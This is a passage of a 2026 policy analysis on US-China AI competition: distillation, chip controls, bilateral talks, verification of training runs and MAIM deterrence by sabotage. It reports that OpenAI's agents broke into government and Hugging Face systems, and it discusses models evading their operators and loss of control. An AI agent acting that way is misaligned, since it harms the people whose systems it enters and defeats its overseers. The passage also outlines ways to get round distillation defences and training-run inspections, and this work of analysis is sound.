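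A policy that did not reduce the real US lead could therefore make it look as though China had nearly caught up. Officials who already fear that China is about to overtake the United States might then abandon the policy, unless someone they trusted could tell them how good the unreleased models were.

Release delays also do little to prevent loss of control, which could begin inside a company before a model is released. Limits on development address that danger more directly, but unlike release delays, they would reduce the United States' lead.

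Either policy would reduce the companies' revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese competitors would gain all of the lost sales. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together still earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, supports making AI safe before building more powerful systems, even if that means slowing down.

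### Why a follower might slow down too

ChinaTalk compares the way Chinese companies learn from American ones to "drafting", in which a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Chinese companies can copy the answers of American models, adopt methods that Americans have already shown to work, and wait for the price of training material to fall. A company might pay a tenth as much for the same practice tasks a few months after an American competitor bought them.

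Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways companies with less computing power can keep up with the leaders: improving their own methods and data faster than the leaders do, reproducing the leaders' discoveries, and training on the output of the leaders' models. Only the first would let them overtake the leaders. ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect companies short of computing power to improve faster, since they can run fewer experiments. Companies with more computing power can also use the efficient methods that Chinese researchers invent.

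AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models. According to one Chinese news outlet, Zhang thought copying Anthropic's Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. Another outlet said the reason was that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

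But companies that start by following can later take the lead. The same article describes original Chinese work on making models more efficient, and Epoch AI notes that catching up could make it easier to overtake later. If an American slowdown left Chinese companies with little to copy, they would have more reason to do original research, and they would already know which approaches had worked. Their progress would probably slow at first, but nobody knows for how long.

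### Cutting off distillation

Distillation lets a company skip some of the most expensive training. American companies now use more than half of their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from its successes, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Another model trained on the first model's outputs can gain some of the same skills at lower cost. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

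Chinese companies have collected far more material than that from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had gathered about 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax gathered about 13 million of them. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba's campaign, which focused on software engineering and long tasks, accounted for 151 million exchanges. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

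Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for signs of large-scale copying. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse as suspected distillation. It says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1%.

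These are the companies' own figures, and the defences have gaps. According to ChinaTalk, middlemen in China resell access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. A customer who uses a model for programming can still see the code it writes and the tools it uses, and can test whether the code works. Programming is the skill an AI system most needs to help build its successor.

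A fall in the number of copied messages does not measure how far Chinese models will fall behind. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that companies use much of this material just to clean and improve data they already have, and judges that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February had very mixed effects. Saif Khan, a co-author of the report by Fist and colleagues, told a journalist that the gap could almost double without distillation.

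Blocking distillation would lengthen the United States' lead, but it would also weaken one of the main reasons to expect China to slow down if the United States did. If China could no longer learn from American models, it would make progress in other ways, and much of that progress would continue whatever American companies did. Supporters of a slowdown therefore cannot claim the full benefit of both blocking distillation and China's dependence on American models.

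### How far chip controls protect the lead

Chinese companies also need chips, both to build their own models and to benefit from American ones. The smaller a Chinese model is than the American model it copies, the less it can learn. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that China's access to foreign chips reduces the American advantage to about ten times. They list four ways in which China gets this access:

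- Washington has approved sales of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in restricted chips.
- Foreign factories may make chips for companies that secretly act for Chinese customers.
- Chinese companies rent the best American chips in data centres abroad.

If each doubling of computing power adds 3.25 months of lead, a fall in the US computing advantage from 50–100 times to ten times shortens the lead by 7.5 to 11 months, before accounting for distillation. That is two to three times the loss from halving US computing power. A government could therefore make up for a modest slowdown by closing some of these routes. Officials who approve large chip sales to China are also giving up lead time, even as they say the country cannot spare three months for safety.

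The H200, which has been approved for sale, exceeds the performance threshold in American export rules by almost ten times, according to the Institute for Progress. Rented chips may matter as much as these sales. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand, while China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

Nobody knows exactly how much computing power China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it in two ways, from the supply of chips and from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Both estimates came to the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, but the article claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. If the figure were off by a factor of two, the expected lead would change by 3.25 months.

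Chinese-made chips will not replace imports soon. Feith cites IFP's estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Blablová and Rahman find in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware is closing the gap on several measures, but that the leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

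An American advantage based on chip controls lasts only as long as the controls do. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls hardware the clearest American advantage, but notes that China's hold over critical minerals has made Washington reluctant to retaliate in disputes. China could use that hold to get the controls relaxed. If that happened during a long slowdown, the United States could lose its lead much faster than IFP's figures suggest. Chinese start-ups also have less money to spend on chips, as Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026. A boom in Chinese investment would weaken that constraint even if the controls held.

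### When AI helps to build AI

IFP's estimate relies on past trends, which might not last if AI does most of the work of building its successors. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks this change would favour the United States. Parrack puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that more computing power would allow more AI researchers and experiments to run at once. American companies that slowed down but kept their chips might be able to speed up again if China came close.

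Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its computing power while the United States could not. If four American companies shared the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project with all of China's chips. By the formula above, that would give each company a lead of less than four months, before accounting for distillation. China's government has not pooled its computing power, but an American slowdown might give it a reason to.

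A ban on automated research would be riskier than a limit on computing power. Suppose American companies already had AI that could double the speed of research but agreed not to use it, and China was 6.5 months behind. Chinese companies would reach that level in 6.5 months. If they then used their AI to double their speed, they could catch up with the American companies in another 6.5 months, so the American lead would last 13 months. It would last longer if a chip shortage kept China from doubling its speed, and less time if automation more than doubled the speed of research.

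The evidence that AI progress is accelerating is mixed. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's own tests showed faster progress beginning with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If Amodei is right that progress has been drastically faster since about the start of the summer, a six-month lead means a larger gap in ability than it used to, and a mistake about how fast China is moving would be harder to correct.

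Theft could end the lead at once. Fist and colleagues write that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights. A country that stole a model capable of automating research could use it to improve its own models. An American company that slowed down to improve its security would give up a few months of its lead to help protect the rest from theft.

### What would show that slowing down loses the lead

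Only a few studies have tried to estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down, and they share much of their data. ChinaTalk relies on IFP and Epoch AI, and Khan's estimate that the gap would almost double is not independent support for IFP. Fist and colleagues attribute their seven-month figure for distillation to an estimate from the American AI industry, which wants the government to act against copying. None of the studies is based on a real slowdown, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

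A real slowdown could prove these studies wrong. If American companies halved the computing power they used for development, then by IFP's figures the lead would shrink by about two or three months and then stop shrinking. If it kept shrinking while China's computing power grew no faster than America's, Chinese progress would depend less on the United States than the studies assume. The clearest sign that the lead was gone would be a Chinese model that beat every American one, including unreleased ones, on tests that neither side could prepare for.

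China's response to Mythos might have been an early test of how much distillation matters, because Anthropic's limits on access gave Chinese companies little chance to copy the model. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have a model of that level by the end of 2026, about eight months after Mythos, which is close to the usual gap. If they did so without copying Mythos, distillation may matter less than IFP estimates. But Chinese companies could learn from other American models in the meantime, so this evidence would not be conclusive.

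Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest the opposite. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies just as American companies were strengthening their defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months, up from three to six. On one index, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, although part of the difference is due to a recent change in the index's method.

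If the gap widens, it will suggest that China depends on American chips and models. It will not suggest that Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did, because American companies were releasing stronger models throughout those months. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is too short to show whether they would, since the measured gap has varied between four and 14 months without any slowdown.

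## US–China talks and ways to make restraint mutual

A country that slows down alone has to guess how its rival will respond. An agreement would reduce that uncertainty, and inspections could show whether the rival was complying. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI.

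### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine to launch its missiles. The agreement included no way to verify compliance, and Russia was not a party to it.

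Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. According to The Next Web, Trump confirmed on the flight home that AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips had been on the agenda. GCSP's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

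Xi's visit to Washington in September produced firmer results. Both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with the next session due by the end of November. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks. They had already held a first session, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence.

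The two governments disagree about whether their talks should lead to global governance of AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and wants the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

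Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the meeting contains this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese account says only that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent also did not explain how much human involvement would be enough, such as whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve an operation at the start and leave the rest to machines.

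The same day, Trump made a broader announcement that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super", but he gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared the US would lose its lead. At a separate meeting in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

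| Meeting | Both governments put in writing | One side announced |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People control any decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| May 2026, Beijing | Nothing about AI | United States: a protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | United States: possible talks on runaway agents and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons |
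| November 2026, Shenzhen | No specific new commitment on AI | United States: human involvement in major military operations, and "joint guardrails". China: closer coordination on AI safety |

The talks have not slowed the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, and China threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that a technological lead was the best American defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two sides had scheduled their next session for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

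### The incident channel

The channel deals with the danger that one country mistakes an accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if agents got into sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

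To work, the channel needs a definition of an incident and someone at each end to answer, but the September announcement provided neither. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer compared the channel with the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin, but noted that most governments have no AI department to call, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Even if it works, one side may not answer. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

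A government also cannot report an incident it does not know about. OpenAI took more than a week to trace the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. New York's AI law gives companies about 72 hours to report a serious incident, but that deadline is of little use if the company has not noticed the incident. The channel therefore depends on how well companies monitor their own systems and how quickly they must tell their governments.

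A good communication channel between the United States and China could prevent a war that neither side wanted. It would do little about loss of control over AI unless one country warned the other early enough for it to protect its systems, and it would not slow AI development.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) instead proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange information that helped both do so.

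The most valuable exchanges would be about testing, such as how to check whether a model can design new pathogens or deliberately evade its operators. Testing for an ability can be close to building it, so Sheehan would share only methods that help safety far more than capability. If a method made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. American researchers have more experience with this work, while Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system of registration, testing and technical standards that they revise often.

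Sheehan's plan does not require either side to believe the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans can ask how they test for it, and the answers will often show whether anyone has done the testing. The answers are evidence of understanding rather than good intentions, but they still matter because officials who know nothing about a rival's precautions are likely to assume there are none.

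In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, when only one government believes that AI is dangerous, the other races and the worried one follows. Examining the same test results might also lead both governments to share the fear that makes mutual restraint possible. But the results would reveal how capable each side's models are, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous. Exchanging test methods without the scores would avoid much of this problem but would be less persuasive.

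Sheehan argues that the United States should not trade looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety, because a government that tackles a difficult technical problem only as a concession will do it badly. The two issues may be hard to separate because the same two officials are responsible for both AI and trade. Greer said that sales of advanced chips were not part of the September talks, but Beijing is eager to stop new export controls, and friendly talks about AI help it keep relations calm.

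The plan doesn't need Russia, which has no frontier developer to exchange methods with. The plan's main weakness is that both countries could get better at testing and keep racing. Sheehan accepts that it may not be enough. Better methods would greatly reduce the danger if it comes mainly from carelessness. But the two countries would also need to agree on a limit if nobody can make superintelligence safe in the time a race allows.

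### Counting chips and checking training runs

In a trust dilemma, each side wants to keep to a limit if it believes the other will, and inspections can give each side that confidence. Most proposals start with chips, partly because few factories can make the best ones.

Several governments already use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models need extra scrutiny. GCSP lists South Korea's AI law, a Chinese safety framework and a bipartisan American draft bill, all with a reference point near 10²⁶ operations. These rules impose duties such as testing and reporting. None forbids a larger run, but a treaty could use the same measure to set a ceiling.

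An inspector can convert such a ceiling into chips and days. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice. A run of *C* operations on *N* chips therefore takes about

*C* / (3.5 × 10¹⁹ × *N*) days.

ChinaTalk's rough estimate puts China's computing power at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. If China hid a small part of that from inspectors, the formula gives these times:

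| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 (1%) | About 40 megawatts | 3.4 months | 2.8 years |
| 280,000 (10%) | About 400 megawatts | 10 days | 3.4 months |

A count that missed 1% of the chips could therefore enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷ for a few years, but not one of 10²⁶. Satellites could also probably find the larger hidden site, which would use as much electricity as a city, whereas the smaller one would look like an ordinary data centre.

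Inspectors would compare the chips in each declared data centre with the manufacturers' sales records. Missing chips would be one sign of a violation, and an undeclared building with heavy power lines and cooling equipment would be another. But outside estimates of how many chips China has are too rough for this comparison, so a reliable count would have to start with the factories' records. The count would also force Beijing to reveal smuggled chips, which it would be unlikely to do unless Washington promised not to seize them or punish the companies that bought them.

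Finding the chips does not show what they are doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a record of the data and settings. An inspector could then pick a chip, read its fingerprint and repeat a short part of the training to see whether the record is true. If a forbidden run uses a share *f* of the declared chips, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is

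1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of the chips were involved in the run, 300 checks would find it 95% of the time. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the chips, and the checks would not cover chips that the inspectors do not know about.

Other violations would be harder to detect. A developer could split a training run among several small sites, though this would slow it down. A fixed ceiling would also become less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then after two years a run that now takes 28,000 hidden chips more than three months would take them less than two weeks. The ceiling would have to fall over time, or inspectors would have to test what the models can do. A limit on training might also miss automated research altogether, because thousands of AI agents developing their successor use chips in much the same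 way as agents serving customers.

Verification would reduce each government's need to trust its rival's promises, but both would still need a good deal of trust in the inspectors, who might steal secrets or learn where to aim a cyberattack. Both governments would probably want to exempt military data centres, where a forbidden project could be hidden. The Biological Weapons Convention avoided such disputes by omitting inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for two decades. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

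Russia would not have to sign at first. Even if it met its 2030 target of one exaflop of computing power, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take it between about six months and eight years, depending on the numerical precision the target refers to. But the treaty would have to stop American and Chinese companies from moving their chips to Russia or any other country outside it, and those companies would need security good enough to stop Russia from stealing models it could not train itself.

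### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a supplier to AI companies and the US military, when the paper was published. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

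Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage can deter states from seeking superintelligence, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a state builds such a system and loses control of it, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project either way. They could secretly corrupt the training run, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the building. A state that expects this response gains nothing by trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers.

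Katzke and Futerman use the same threat of attack as a reason not to race. But such a threat prevents a race only if the rival believes that it will be attacked if it crosses a line and left alone if it does not. It can believe both only if it is clear where the line is.

Detection is the hardest part. A government can photograph a data centre, but an intelligence explosion could begin there without changing the building or its power use. An attack might then come too late or hit a harmless project. A government might think that a rival's success would be 20 times as bad as the consequences of an attack that was certain to work. It would then gain by attacking whenever it saw more than a 5% chance that the rival was about to succeed. A government that feared defeat more would need even weaker evidence. At the 5% threshold, 19 out of 20 attacks would hit projects that posed no such threat.

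Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states should make their data centres more transparent to one another. That would reduce false alarms, but it would require much of the same access as verifying a limit. They also acknowledge that monitoring rival projects and defining thresholds are among the "wicked" problems that have no purely technical solution.

Another objection is that sabotage could start a war. An American president might treat the bombing of a data centre in Virginia like any other attack on the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on a ladder of responses, so that each side knows what response an action will bring, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Covert sabotage is the least dangerous step on such a ladder, but it is a poor warning because the victim may mistake it for a software fault.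 A victim could also mistake a real fault for sabotage, in which case the incident channel would be useful.

A state could also hide a project, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips through shipping records, inventories and location features in the chips, mainly to keep them away from terrorists. The same records could help expose a secret project. Placing data centres where a rival can reach them is harder to arrange. Each government would have to leave its most valuable industry open to attack for deterrence to work, while its companies tried to protect their models from theft.

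MAIM requires confidence that a rival will read the evidence correctly and stay calm, though not trust in its goodwill. It also depends on Russia more than the other two approaches do. Russia has skilled state hackers, nuclear weapons and no frontier AI industry that its victims could sabotage in return, and IAPS thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack other countries' projects. An understanding between the United States and China about what would trigger sabotage would not bind Russia. Even if all three countries kept to such an understanding, they could end up sabotaging one another, as the United States and China do in Root's model.

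Wang is now chief AI officer at Meta, which owns the kind of data centre that MAIM would put at risk. In November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are.

### Whether going first helps the bargaining

Under Sheehan's plan, neither side loses leverage by acting first, because the two sides don't trade safety measures for concessions. A country that already tests its models carefully has more to teach the other and is easier to believe.

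The United States can use its lead as leverage in negotiating a verified limit. If it slowed down before the talks began, Beijing would already have part of what it wanted and less reason to admit inspectors. Chan also thinks that Trump's confidence in the lead makes him more willing to talk. A slowdown that seemed to let China catch up could end that willingness.

Chinese officials have called American proposals for a slowdown an attempt to hold China back, and a real American slowdown would be the best answer to that charge. The history of nuclear testing offers evidence both for and against one side restraining itself first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 with a long series of tests that included the largest bomb ever exploded. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United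 States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the three countries signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests. Kennedy risked little by going first because both sides could detect such tests from a distance and his condition let him resume testing if Moscow did.

An American president could copy Kennedy by announcing a slowdown of a few months and offering to extend it if China did the same. Halving American computing power for that time would shorten the country's lead by no more than about three months, according to rough estimates based on the Institute for Progress's figures. But nobody can yet detect a training run as reliably as a nuclear explosion, so the United States might do better to open some of its data centres to inspectors first. That would not shorten its lead if the inspectors kept its secrets, and it would give both countries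 practice with the methods a treaty would need.

Under MAIM, slowing down makes a country safer only if its rivals can tell it has slowed down. A government that believes a hidden project is still running has as much reason to attack as before. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary pauses by companies cannot change the competition between states. But a country that slows down could still sabotage a rival that carried on, though it would have to decide whether stopping the rival was worth risking a war.
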